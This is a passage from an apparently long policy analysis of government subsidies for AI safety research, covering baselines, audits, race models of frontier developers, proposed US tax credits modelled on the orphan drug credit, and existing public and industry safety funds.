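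Applying the same definition to past and present spending is hard on small firms, which may never have kept the records it requires. If the agency fills the gaps with a cautious estimate, say 20% above what the surviving records show, an honest firm that spent $10 million and can document all of it gets a baseline of $12 million and loses $500,000 a year in subsidy. If the agency accepts the firm's own estimate, a firm that has lost records of its past spending can claim a lower baseline and receive a larger grant.

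Using group accounts guards against manipulation through new subsidiaries and matching funds from related companies. The baseline should cover every company under common control. When the group buys a laboratory, the baseline should rise by the amount the laboratory used to spend. Otherwise a developer could show growth through acquisitions without adding any research. Minority shareholdings, which are common between AI developers and their cloud suppliers, are harder to handle. The baseline should depend on who controls a company, not who works there, so researchers who leave a developer to found a really independent laboratory shouldn't take a share of its baseline with them.

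Averaging over several years removes most of the gain from bunching. A firm can still move work from one period to the next, but it has to delay the work for longer. But a start-up that expands in the first year of a three-year period may run out of cash while waiting for settlement, so the agency could pay part of the grant each year and correct the total at the end.

A clawback lets the government recover money if an audit finds a false baseline, or if the firm cuts its safety research soon after being paid. But a right to repayment is worth little against a bankrupt company, as the Maine mills show. The agency could instead withhold a fifth of each grant until the final audit, so that it has some money it doesn't need to sue for. However, at 10% interest, waiting three years for $1 million costs an honest firm about $249,000. A clawback triggered by any later cut in spending would also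 punish a start-up that loses its funding or a team whose research reaches a dead end, so firms with uncertain prospects might not apply. It is fairer to limit full repayment to false claims.

Outside audits make all the other rules enforceable if the auditor has no stake in the payment. In Maine, both the adviser and the company that enrolled the mill took a percentage of the mill's payments, so neither had a reason to question the baseline. A safety agency should choose and pay the auditors itself and ban fees that depend on the size of the grant. It should also publish written rulings on borderline arrangements, because a general ban on manipulation leaves honest firms unsure which reorganisations are allowed.

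Audits also have a fixed cost, which matters most for small grants. If a thorough audit of past and present spending costs $200,000, that is less than 1% of a $25 million grant to a leading developer but 40% of a $500,000 grant to a small laboratory. For the small laboratory, a plain match with a low cap would cost less than a grant with a baseline, even counting the extra windfall.

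## Whether the subsidy buys safety or frees money for faster development

A subsidy can pay for real, honestly reported safety research and still speed up the development that makes the research necessary. A developer uses the same money and chips for safety and capability research, so public money for safety can free up resources for capability research.

### Spare cash and cheaper safety

A subsidy for safety research that a developer would have funded anyway is a windfall, which the developer can spend on training a bigger model. A subsidy on additional safety spending makes safety research cheaper relative to faster development. Trout notes that racing firms may spend too much or too little on safety research, depending on how its returns compare with those of other research. Only the subsidy on additional spending raises the returns to safety research.

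Suppose a developer has $1 billion for research and can't quickly raise more. Without a subsidy, it puts $100 million into safety and $900 million into capabilities. The table uses the subsidy formulas from earlier and ignores any spare cash the developer would put back into safety.

| Subsidy | Elasticity | Total safety research | Developer's own safety spending | Left for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
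| None | – | $100 million | $100 million | $900 million |
| 25% match | 1 | $133.3 million | $100 million | $900 million |
| 25% incremental grant, baseline $100 million | 1 | $133.3 million | $125 million | $875 million |
| 25% match | 0.3 | $109 million | $81.8 million | $918.2 million |
| 25% incremental grant, baseline $100 million | 0.3 | $109 million | $106.8 million | $893.2 million |
| 25% of past spending of $100 million | Any | $100 million | $75 million | $925 million |

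The match and the incremental grant produce the same amount of safety research, but the match always leaves the developer with $25 million more. At an elasticity of 0.3, the estimate for large firms in general R&D, the match adds $9 million to safety research and $18 million to capability research.

Whether a developer would spend the freed money on faster development depends on how short of money it is. A company that can raise billions of dollars has probably already funded every capability project it considers worthwhile, so the freed money may go to its shareholders. But *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI as a winner-take-most race in which firms invest more than the social returns justify. Firms in such a race have a strong motive to invest any money they can get.

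The sums are also small beside a leading developer's budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If that share applied to the $5.9 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, safety would have received about $354 million. A 25% match on that amount would be about $89 million, less than the company spends on compute in two days. Spare cash matters more to a smaller developer trying to catch up.

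### When the discount covers speed as well

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a subsidy on computing that developers can use for any purpose. Each developer in their model buys compute and splits it between performance, which raises its chance of winning a fixed prize, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts every developer. With X_P for performance compute and X_S for safety compute,

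performance = B × X_P^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × X_S^α / performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. θ describes the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is positive, a more capable system takes more work to make safe.

When identical developers all get cheaper compute, safety improves only if α is greater than θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of compute. Its odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 29% if θ is 2 and rise by about 19% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in every case. They did not prove this condition or their other claims.

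A safety grant is narrower than this, since it should lower only the price of safety compute. Jensen and colleagues don't consider separate prices, but for two identical developers the extension is short. Write r_S for the price of safety compute and r_P for the price of performance compute. If θ is positive and α is at most 0.5, the conditions for each developer's best choice imply that equilibrium safety rises and falls with

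r_P^(θβ) / r_S^α

With equal prices, this gives the same condition as before. With separate prices, a discount on safety compute alone always makes the outcome safer. The developers also buy more performance compute, partly because winning is worth more when the race is less likely to end in disaster, but this doesn't cancel the gain in safety.

The formula also shows how much relabelling would stop a safety subsidy from improving safety. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, a 25% discount on safety compute improves safety unless the price of performance compute falls by more than about 13%. The price would fall that far if developers could pass off just over half of each extra dollar of performance compute as safety work. With θ at 4, capability gains are more dangerous and just over a quarter would be enough, so the definition of safety research has to be stricter.

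A lump sum has no effect on either kind of spending in this model, because developers can already buy as much compute as they find worthwhile.

### When firms have limited resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume the opposite in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms.

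The effect of extra resources on safety reverses at a critical number of firms. With fewer firms, achieving AGI has positive expected value for a firm, and extra resources may make development safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), an account of the research from the school where two of the three economists work. With more firms, the expected value is negative and extra resources make development riskier. Firms still race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

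These results hold generally in the model and don't depend on a calibration, but an agency can't determine from them whether today's industry is above or below the critical number. They also concern resources that a firm can use freely, so they apply to the windfall part of a subsidy and not to the discount on safety.

When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry shifts towards speed and the risk rises. A generous grant that keeps one more frontier developer in the race could therefore do harm even if the developer spends it on safety. The high subsidy shares and advance payments that suit small firms are safer to offer to independent safety laboratories, which aren't racing to build AGI, than to start-ups that are. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain.

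### When safer development leads to a faster race

A developer may also speed up because safety research has made fast development less dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs that divide their compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Building it earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

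A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the race, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize favours early arrival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common speed limit set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only r. In Gan's calibration, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month for a racing lab and 0.25% under the common limit. Most of the difference comes from the prize.

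The formula doesn't depend on the price of safety research, so a subsidy doesn't weaken the reward for arriving first. Gan tests what happens when every lab has to put more of its compute into safety.

| Safety share at every lab | Share for capability research in a race | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk under a common limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
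| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk by more than 21 percentage points, even though the labs respond by increasing the compute they put into capability research by half. Interpolating between Gan's other results gives a risk of about 46% for labs that raised safety to 25% but kept capability research at 50%. The extra capability research therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk that the added safety research would otherwise bring.

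That response is probably smaller in reality than in the model. The model's labs put 75% of their compute into capability research and 25% into safety, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because their payoffs don't include revenue from customers, but a real developer needs that revenue.

The comparison with 4.1% also depends on a drastic common limit. At a 5% safety share, the limit cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute and lengthens an 18-month race to 69 months. If the limit could add no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%, not far below the 53.6% risk with a 25% safety share and no limit on speed.

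Gan proves the hurdle formula from assumptions about how delay reduces danger, but the percentages also depend on chosen numbers. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that racing labs would choose a 50% research share. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the common limit lowers the risk to 3.8%, a much smaller gain in percentage points.

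Gan also imposes the safety shares by rule, whereas firms offered a subsidy choose their own. By the formula used earlier, raising safety spending fivefold requires a subsidy share of 80% at an elasticity of 1, and more than 99% at an elasticity of 0.3. A 25% match at an elasticity of 1 would raise a lab's safety share only from 5% to about 6.7%. An ordinary match would therefore achieve much less than the last row of the table suggests.

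An agency could attach a speed condition to the grant, but a condition that binds only one lab reduces risk much less than one that binds every lab. When one of three labs adopts the very slow pace of the common limit, its two rivals cut their research shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three.

Grant audits might also help by showing rivals when a firm slows its capability research. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster. It proves that the race ends by a definite point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but that racing forever can be an equilibrium if they find out only after a delay. The model has no safety spending or subsidies, but it suggests that an agency should promptly publish how much computing each recipient devotes to capability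 research.

### Taking the chips from customers or from capability research

Even with more money, a developer can't always buy more chips at short notice. If its compute is fixed for the next few months, each extra hour of safety computing has to be taken from serving customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks which of these two sources a regulator should choose for a single developer.

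In the main calibration, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger. Slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan proves that the better source depends on how much compute customers would get once the developer had reached its final capability level. If that amount is above a threshold, the compute should come from customers, but if it is below, some should come from capability research too.

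The threshold is 63.5% of all compute in the main case, but it depends heavily on how customers value extra service. Under the other assumptions Gan tests, it ranges from 36.5% to far above 100%. A threshold above 100% would mean that capability research is always the cheaper source. Capability research is also the cheaper source if it already takes more than about 64% of the developer's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This figure includes free users and internal use, so it suggests but does not prove that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research.

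A subsidy leaves the developer to choose whether to take chips for safety work from capability research or from customers. A company that wants to win a race will take them from customers if it can. The agency could therefore bar a company from raising capability research's share of its compute while it receives the grant. In Gan's racing model, applying this rule to all three labs would keep them from undoing a quarter of the safety gain. Developers would need better records to comply, since Anthropic's 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels.

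For the same loss of service to customers, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%, while concentrating the safety work early in the period lowers it to about 51%. Early work lowers the risk more because the knowledge it produces protects against all later danger. A subsidy share that starts high and then falls would encourage early work, though a sudden rush of money could push up researchers' pay.

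Gan then varies the assumptions about how safety research works. In most cases, a regulator who has to fix the compute shares in advance does almost as well as one who knows which assumptions are correct. The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities, where the error can reach 5.9 percentage points in the main case. This is another reason to look closely at projects such as work on human feedback.

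### When customers cut back instead

Safety spending can also fall at a different company. In Tsoy's model of a provider and its business customers, the final level of safety is the higher of what the provider would reach alone and what the businesses want.

Suppose the provider's business customers want a safety level of 100 and the provider's work reaches 60, so the businesses supply the other 40. If a subsidy raises the provider's part to 75, the businesses cut theirs to 25 and the total stays at 100. The subsidy has freed money that the businesses can spend on anything. If the government subsidises the businesses instead and they now want 120, the final product becomes safer, even though the provider may do a little less.

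But a subsidy to the provider raises the total when the provider already does all the safety work, which is more likely when it has many customers. Tsoy proves these results for identical businesses and an AI model that doesn't drive any of them out of the market. The results don't cover catastrophes, and the main mathematical model has only one provider, so they don't show how a subsidy would affect a race between developers.

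### Which developer to support

A subsidy also changes the race by helping some developers more than others. Jensen and colleagues compare the effect of making compute cheaper for one of two developers with the effect of giving its rival the same discount.

| Difference between the developers | Circumstances | Subsidy that does more for safety |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from its compute | Performance makes safety much harder | To the more productive developer, though no subsidy may be better still |
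| One gets more performance from its compute | Performance barely affects safety, and any developer can cause a disaster | To the less productive developer |
| One believes safety is harder to achieve | The beliefs are very far apart, and only the winner can cause a disaster | To the more worried developer |
| One believes safety is harder to achieve | The beliefs are only moderately different | Sometimes to the less worried developer |
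| One expects a disaster to cost it more | Many of the cases tested | To the less worried developer |

Helping the less careful developer could make everyone safer, because that developer reacts more strongly to competition. When the government helps its careful rival, the less careful developer cuts corners to keep up. With the advantage on its side, it can afford to spend more on safety, and the careful rival cuts back less than it would have in the rival's place.

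A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely in this model, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. This works only if performance has no value beyond winning the race. The government would also be picking the winner, which it would not do by offering matching or incremental grants to every developer.

Other work supports the idea that pressure on whoever is behind can be dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which a firm that cuts safety to get ahead encourages its competitors to do the same. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race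 Experiment* (2026), people in two-player races chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies, but this one suggests a drawback to subsidies that widen the leader's advantage.

### How each design divides the money

None of these models compares a match with an incremental grant, so applying them to that choice is inference. Suppose an early mover spent $180 million on safety research last year and would spend $200 million this year without a subsidy, while a late starter spent $20 million and would spend $50 million. With a 25% subsidy share and an elasticity of 1, the early mover raises its spending to $266.7 million and the late starter to $66.7 million under all three designs below.

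| Design | Grant to early mover | Grant to late starter | Extra own spending by early mover | Extra own spending by late starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | $66.7 million | $16.7 million | $0 | $0 |
| Incremental grant, each firm's own past as baseline | $21.7 million | $11.7 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| Incremental grant, common baseline of $40 million | $56.7 million | $6.7 million | $10 million | $10 million |

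The matching grant pays the most to the developer that already spends the most on safety. With individual baselines, the late starter gets a grant worth 17.5% of its safety research, while the early mover gets 8.1%. The early mover also has to spend another $45 million of its own money, which it can't use to keep up with its rival.

Jensen and colleagues' results don't consistently support either pattern. If the early mover is also the more capable developer and performance makes safety much harder, their model supports helping it, as a match does. If the early mover is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, the same help could backfire. The developer that spends the most on safety isn't necessarily the most capable or the most careful, so an agency can't tell from a developer's claims which case applies.

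All three designs cut the price of the next dollar of safety research by 25% for both firms. They differ only in how much cash each firm keeps, and cash has no effect in Jensen and colleagues' model. So if leading developers can raise as much money as they want, the choice of design matters little for the race, and the incremental grant is better because it costs less.

The choice between a matching grant and an incremental grant matters more if resources are scarce, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. The matching grant leaves developers with more money, which brings AGI sooner and, with many competitors, makes it more dangerous. With few competitors, the extra money might lower the risk, but AGI would still arrive sooner. An agency that doesn't know whether there will be few or many competitors has good reason to prefer the incremental grant.

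Individual baselines can also reward delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay entering a market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. A company might put off its own safety research, use what others publish and then collect a large grant for catching up. A common baseline removes that reward. It also requires the same extra $10 million from both firms in the example, instead of placing most of the burden on the early mover. For developers of very different sizes, the agency would have to scale the baseline, for example to each one's total computing before the scheme began. Otherwise a small developer that devoted most of its budget to safety could fall below $40 million and receive nothing.

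## Proposals and programmes for AI safety research, tested with numbers

No government appears to fund safety research at AI companies through matching grants or grants indexed to prior spending. The closest examples are two American tax proposals, neither of which has become law, and a few small funds that mostly pay researchers outside the leading developers.

### A credit for beating last year's spending

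The more detailed proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo published in March 2025 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It proposes giving companies a 25% tax credit for eight kinds of safety and security research. The credit would expire after ten years. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and responds to risks.

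In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the group's proposal with a fictional developer, Matrix, which spends $40 million on qualifying research and earns a $10 million payment. Matrix must spend more than it did last year to qualify, but the 25% rate then applies to the full $40 million.

Haykel argues that the threshold makes the credit reward new research rather than existing research, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose Matrix spent $40 million last year. It gets nothing if it spends $40 million again, but just over $10 million if it spends $40.1 million. If it added $100,000 to its budget every year for five years, it would collect $50.4 million for doing $1.5 million more research than it would have on a flat budget.

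The order of spending also affects how much Matrix earns. It earns $35 million if it spends $60 million next year and $80 million the year after, but only $20 million if it reverses the order. The table compares this scheme with three alternatives, all at a rate of 25%.

| Design | $60 million, then $80 million | $80 million, then $60 million | Marginal incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on all spending if it beats last year's | $35 million | $20 million | 25% while spending keeps rising |
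| Plain match | $35 million | $35 million | 25% |
| Incremental credit above last year's spending | $10 million | $10 million | 2.3% |
| Incremental credit above a fixed $40 million | $15 million | $15 million | 25% |

*The 2.3% uses a 10% discount rate and assumes that spending rises every year.*

A developer whose safety budget grows every year always passes the threshold, so the proposed credit costs as much as a plain match. The developer in the earlier example, which already planned to increase its spending by 50% a year from $20 million, would collect the same $98.9 million windfall over five years.

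The threshold matters more to a firm that is about to cut its research. If Matrix planned to spend between $30 million and $40 million this year, it would gain by raising its spending to just over $40 million, even if the added research were worthless, because the credit would exceed the extra spending. Relabelling other work to cover the gap would cost even less.

The next table assumes an elasticity of 1 and shows what each design would buy from Matrix this year.

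| Planned spending without a subsidy | Proposed credit | Plain match | Incremental credit above $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20 million of extra research for $10 million | $6.7 million for $6.7 million | None, at no cost |
| $40 million | $13.3 million for $13.3 million | $13.3 million for $13.3 million | $13.3 million for $3.3 million |
| $60 million | $20 million for $20 million | $20 million for $20 million | $20 million for $10 million |

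The first row is the best case for the proposal, but the gain may not last. If Matrix skips the credit for a year and spends $20 million, its threshold falls to $20 million. From then on it can spend $26.7 million a year and still collect the credit. Under the benefit function used earlier, this is worth about $1.9 million a year more to Matrix than holding its research at $40 million. The skipped year costs it $3.9 million, so the cut pays for itself within three more years. A safety credit could prevent this by adopting a rule from American special-education law, under which missing a requirement doesn't lower it in later years.

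An incremental credit with a fixed baseline is the better redesign for a fast-growing industry. It gives Matrix the same incentive as a plain match for less than half the money, and a published schedule for raising the baseline would save more. A plain match is simpler and also helps shrinking firms, but it subsidises all the research that firms would have done anyway.

### What the $10 million is worth, and what it covers

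Haykel describes the $10 million both as a tax credit and as income that Matrix doesn't pay tax on, which are very different subsidies. Matrix has a pre-tax income of $1 billion, so it owes $210 million at the federal rate of 21%. A $10 million credit reduces that bill by $10 million, a subsidy share of 25%. Exempting $10 million of income reduces the bill by only $2.1 million, a share of 5.25%. At an elasticity of 1, a match at the lower share would raise research by about 5.5%, compared with 33% at the higher share.

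Haykel suggests that developers running at a loss could receive the credit as a refund or transfer it to another company.

The eight areas are governance, security, safety, fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Human-AI collaboration means research on effective ways for people and AI systems to interact, which could include much of the design work on an ordinary chatbot. Suppose Matrix does $40 million of research on severe risks and another $60 million on privacy and user interfaces. If all $100 million counts and the total is slightly higher than last year's, the credit rises from $10 million to $25 million without any change in what Matrix does.

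The other conditions are easier to defend. Publication lets rivals use the results, and the memo allows companies to redact sensitive findings. A ten-year term gives firms more certainty than the federal research credit did when Congress kept letting it expire. The public risk policy would require little extra work from the leading developers because, as Haykel notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one.

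### The safety credit in *Racing to Safety*

Arbel's safety research credit is part of a larger plan in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026). They argue that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic estimated that 6% of its research compute in one week went to safety, which implies a ratio of about 16 to 1, near the bottom of that range.

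They tell lawmakers who fear losing a race with China that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. The plan also includes tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products and would pay for public safety work by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

An earlier version, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also proposed escalating tax penalties. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed that draft, it would reward spending on safety training for staff, alignment research, tests against attackers, and interpretability. The draft recommends starting with broad categories that officials can verify and refining them as the field matures. This gets a scheme running sooner, but the government's windfall payments to companies would be highest in the first years, and companies would lobby to keep any category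 they were used to claiming.

The credit that Narotzki describes depends on a firm's current safety spending, not its past spending, so it would work as a match. Arbel's essay on the plan uses the tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, as its model but doesn't set a rate. The orphan drug credit was 50% until 2017 and has been 25% since. For the $100 million developer at an elasticity of 0.3, raising a match from 25% to 50% would cost another $34.3 million and add $14.1 million of research, or about 41 cents of research for each extra dollar.

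Arbel relies on attestation and audits to deter false claims. According to a summary on Arbel's website, the draft calls for the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to require detailed safety documents and use emerging industry benchmarks. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge the documents. The benchmarks also have a weakness, because Ren and colleagues found that many of them track general capability.

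The draft would also make a developer repay its tax benefits if its systems later cause a significant safety failure, which gives the developer a financial reason to prevent one. If it has received $100 million in credits, research that lowers the chance of such a failure by one percentage point saves it $1 million on average.

But the same rule makes each new credit worth less to a developer that expects to have to repay it. A 25% credit is worth only 15% to a developer that sees a 40% chance of repayment, compared with almost 24% to one that sees a 5% chance. The company whose products most need safety research could therefore have less reason to claim the credit. It would also have a motive to hide accidents, so the repayment rule should at least be milder for failures that a company reports promptly.

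The incentive for customers could cost far more than the research credit. Arbel's example is a 10% tax credit on the price of using a certified AI system. If every customer could claim it, the credit would cost $1.09 billion on the $10.9 billion of revenue that Anthropic expected in the second quarter of 2026. A 25% match on Anthropic's safety compute, as estimated earlier, would cost about $44 million in the same quarter. Unlike a research subsidy, the customer credit also influences foreign developers who want to sell in the United States. But it rewards a company for selling more AI, whether or not the company does any new safety research.

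### What the orphan drug credit achieved

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives companies a tax credit and other benefits for developing drugs that treat rare diseases, now usually defined as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Arbel argues that the Act is a good model for an AI safety credit because drug companies already had plenty of money. The orphan drug credit changed which projects they chose, and a safety credit could likewise affect where a research director assigns engineers.

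The number of drugs approved for rare diseases did rise after the Act. According to *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, American regulators approved about two a year before it and have approved hundreds since. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* puts the earlier rate higher, estimating that 58 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 could have qualified, or roughly three and a half a year.

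It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the tax credit, because the Act also offered research grants, relief from regulatory fees, and seven years in which nobody else could sell the same drug for the same disease. The tax relief was also much larger than the 25% that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. The original credit covered half the cost of clinical trials and companies could deduct the other half, which together cut their tax by about 70% of the trials' cost, according to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*.

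According to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, the most profitable price for a new orphan drug also seems to have risen since 1983, and companies often face little competition even after their legal protection ends. Higher prices would have attracted research even without a tax credit.

Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that the Act led to a large and lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a limited, one-off increase in the stock of drugs for the rarest ones. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but leaves the revenue unchanged, so it has less effect where there is little revenue to earn.

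This finding is a serious problem for the analogy. Research on how to stop an AI system from seeking power may never produce anything a company can sell, so it is more like a drug for one of the rarest diseases. A credit at a single rate would then mostly expand research that is already close to profitable, such as work on product reliability. The finding supports paying a higher share of the costs of exploratory work.

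Drug companies also adapted to the Act's definition of a rare disease. In an earlier paper, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), Yin found that the Act led them to develop drugs for "new" rare diseases, which they created by subdividing diseases that doctors had long recognised. Regulators could at least count patients to decide whether a disease was rare, but an AI safety agency has no comparable number for deciding whether a project is safety research.

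Even the drug industry's own figures imply a large windfall. RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation specialists, cites a 2015 Ernst & Young report on which the industry group BIO collaborated. The report estimated that companies would probably not have developed 67 orphan drugs, 33% of the total, without the credit. If the estimate is right, companies would have developed the other two-thirds anyway. Eyal-Cohen seems aware of the problem, since *CV Mirit Eyal 2026* lists a work in progress called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall".

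RAPS reports that the credit's cost was also forecast to rise from about $2.3 billion in 2017 to more than $15 billion in 2027. Congress halved the rate to 25% in 2017, which RAPS says was expected to save $32.5 billion over ten years. The cost of an uncapped safety credit could grow faster. If it cost $100 million in its first year and claims rose by 50% a year, it would cost $759 million five years later.

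The 2017 cut to the orphan drug tax credit provides a rough test of the credit's effect. In *Not so bad*, BioCentury reported that drug developers and policy scholars thought the cut was unlikely to reduce investment much, because stronger incentives remained. Yang's 2022 master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, compared the number of orphan drugs in development with a control group before and after the cut. The number fell relative to the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was so small that the result is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

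The evidence suggests that the Act as a whole encouraged research on rare diseases, but it doesn't show that a tax credit would have done so by itself. The Act also provided seven years of protected sales, which a safety credit would not.

### What Congress did instead

No bill introduced in Congress in 2025 or 2026 appears to have adopted either credit. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Republicans to put its version in the 2025 budget package. Axios reported at the time that lawmakers would probably find financial incentives easier to accept, because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules. Congress passed the package without the credit.

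Since then, lawmakers have worked mainly on rules. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 House draft that would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI systems, and require large developers to report serious safety incidents. Its sponsors later split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 of them had left the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for managing severe risks and accept outside audits.

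Senate negotiators discussed requiring developers by law to take reasonable precautions and having government auditors test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, so such a law is unlikely to pass. If it did, a safety credit would need to exclude the plans and tests that the law made compulsory.

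Lawmakers have proposed using the tax code for other purposes. FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* covers a bill for a 30% credit on the cost of training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. Congress Docket's *Cameron's Law* (2025) tracks a bill to restore the orphan drug credit to 50%, which has not advanced since its introduction in February 2025. Academic tax proposals can also find a sponsor quickly. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill based on a law article that proposed a tax on AI companies, payable in shares, as the article's authors describe in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

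### Funds that already pay for safety research

The Alignment Project is the largest public fund described here. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. *The Alignment Project* invites applications from universities, non-profits and companies, though companies face additional terms. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, and some researchers also receive computing resources from Amazon Web Services.

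By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its other backers include public bodies from Canada and Australia.

AI companies pay into this fund, whereas they would receive money from a matching grant. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money doesn't influence which projects get funding. The contribution is voluntary, and no rule links it to what OpenAI spends on its own research.

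| Programme | Money | Who can receive it | Where company money comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million in total | Universities, non-profits and companies | Voluntary gifts to the fund |
| Challenge Fund (UK AI Security Institute) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Universities and non-profits | No contribution required |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million in total | Independent researchers | Four AI companies helped to finance it |
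| Thinking Machines Lab's grants | Up to $50,000 in computing credits | Outside researchers | The company supplies the credits |

None of these programmes advertises a match or a baseline, but the Challenge Fund requires applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The fund pays monthly in arrears, and in advance only in exceptional cases. The institute has also funded 20 projects on how AI failures could spread through systems such as hospitals and energy grids, for about £4 million in total, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

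The AI Safety Fund has no government money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropists in October 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that the Forum, the companies' industry body, has run the fund directly since the original administrator announced its own closure in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for the company's own model-training service, so the grants cost the company less than their face value if it charges more for the service than it spends running it.

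Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, recommends a research consortium under two US federal science agencies. AI companies would contribute in kind, with computing credits and access to their models. In return they would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to the results, and the right to use them commercially. This is close to a matching grant, but the proposal sets no ratio between public and private contributions. To set one, the agencies would have to put a price on access to an unreleased model as well as on computing.

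The existing funds are small beside the developers' own budgets. The Alignment Project has £27 million (about $36 million), while Anthropic alone may have used about $354 million of compute on safety in the first half of 2026, if its 6% estimate is typical. If Anthropic would have spent that much without a subsidy and had an elasticity of 0.3, a 25% match would have cost about $96 million over those six months and added $32 million of research. The Alignment Project could add as much research with its $36 million if about nine-tenths of the work it pays for would not have happened otherwise.

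That comparison favours outside researchers, but they can't replace developers in every field. Some experiments require an unreleased model or more computing power than any of these grants would buy. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be especially well suited to mechanistic interpretability, so a government could fund that work outside the companies and reserve subsidies for research that only developers can do.

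### Judging a subsidy that five companies receive

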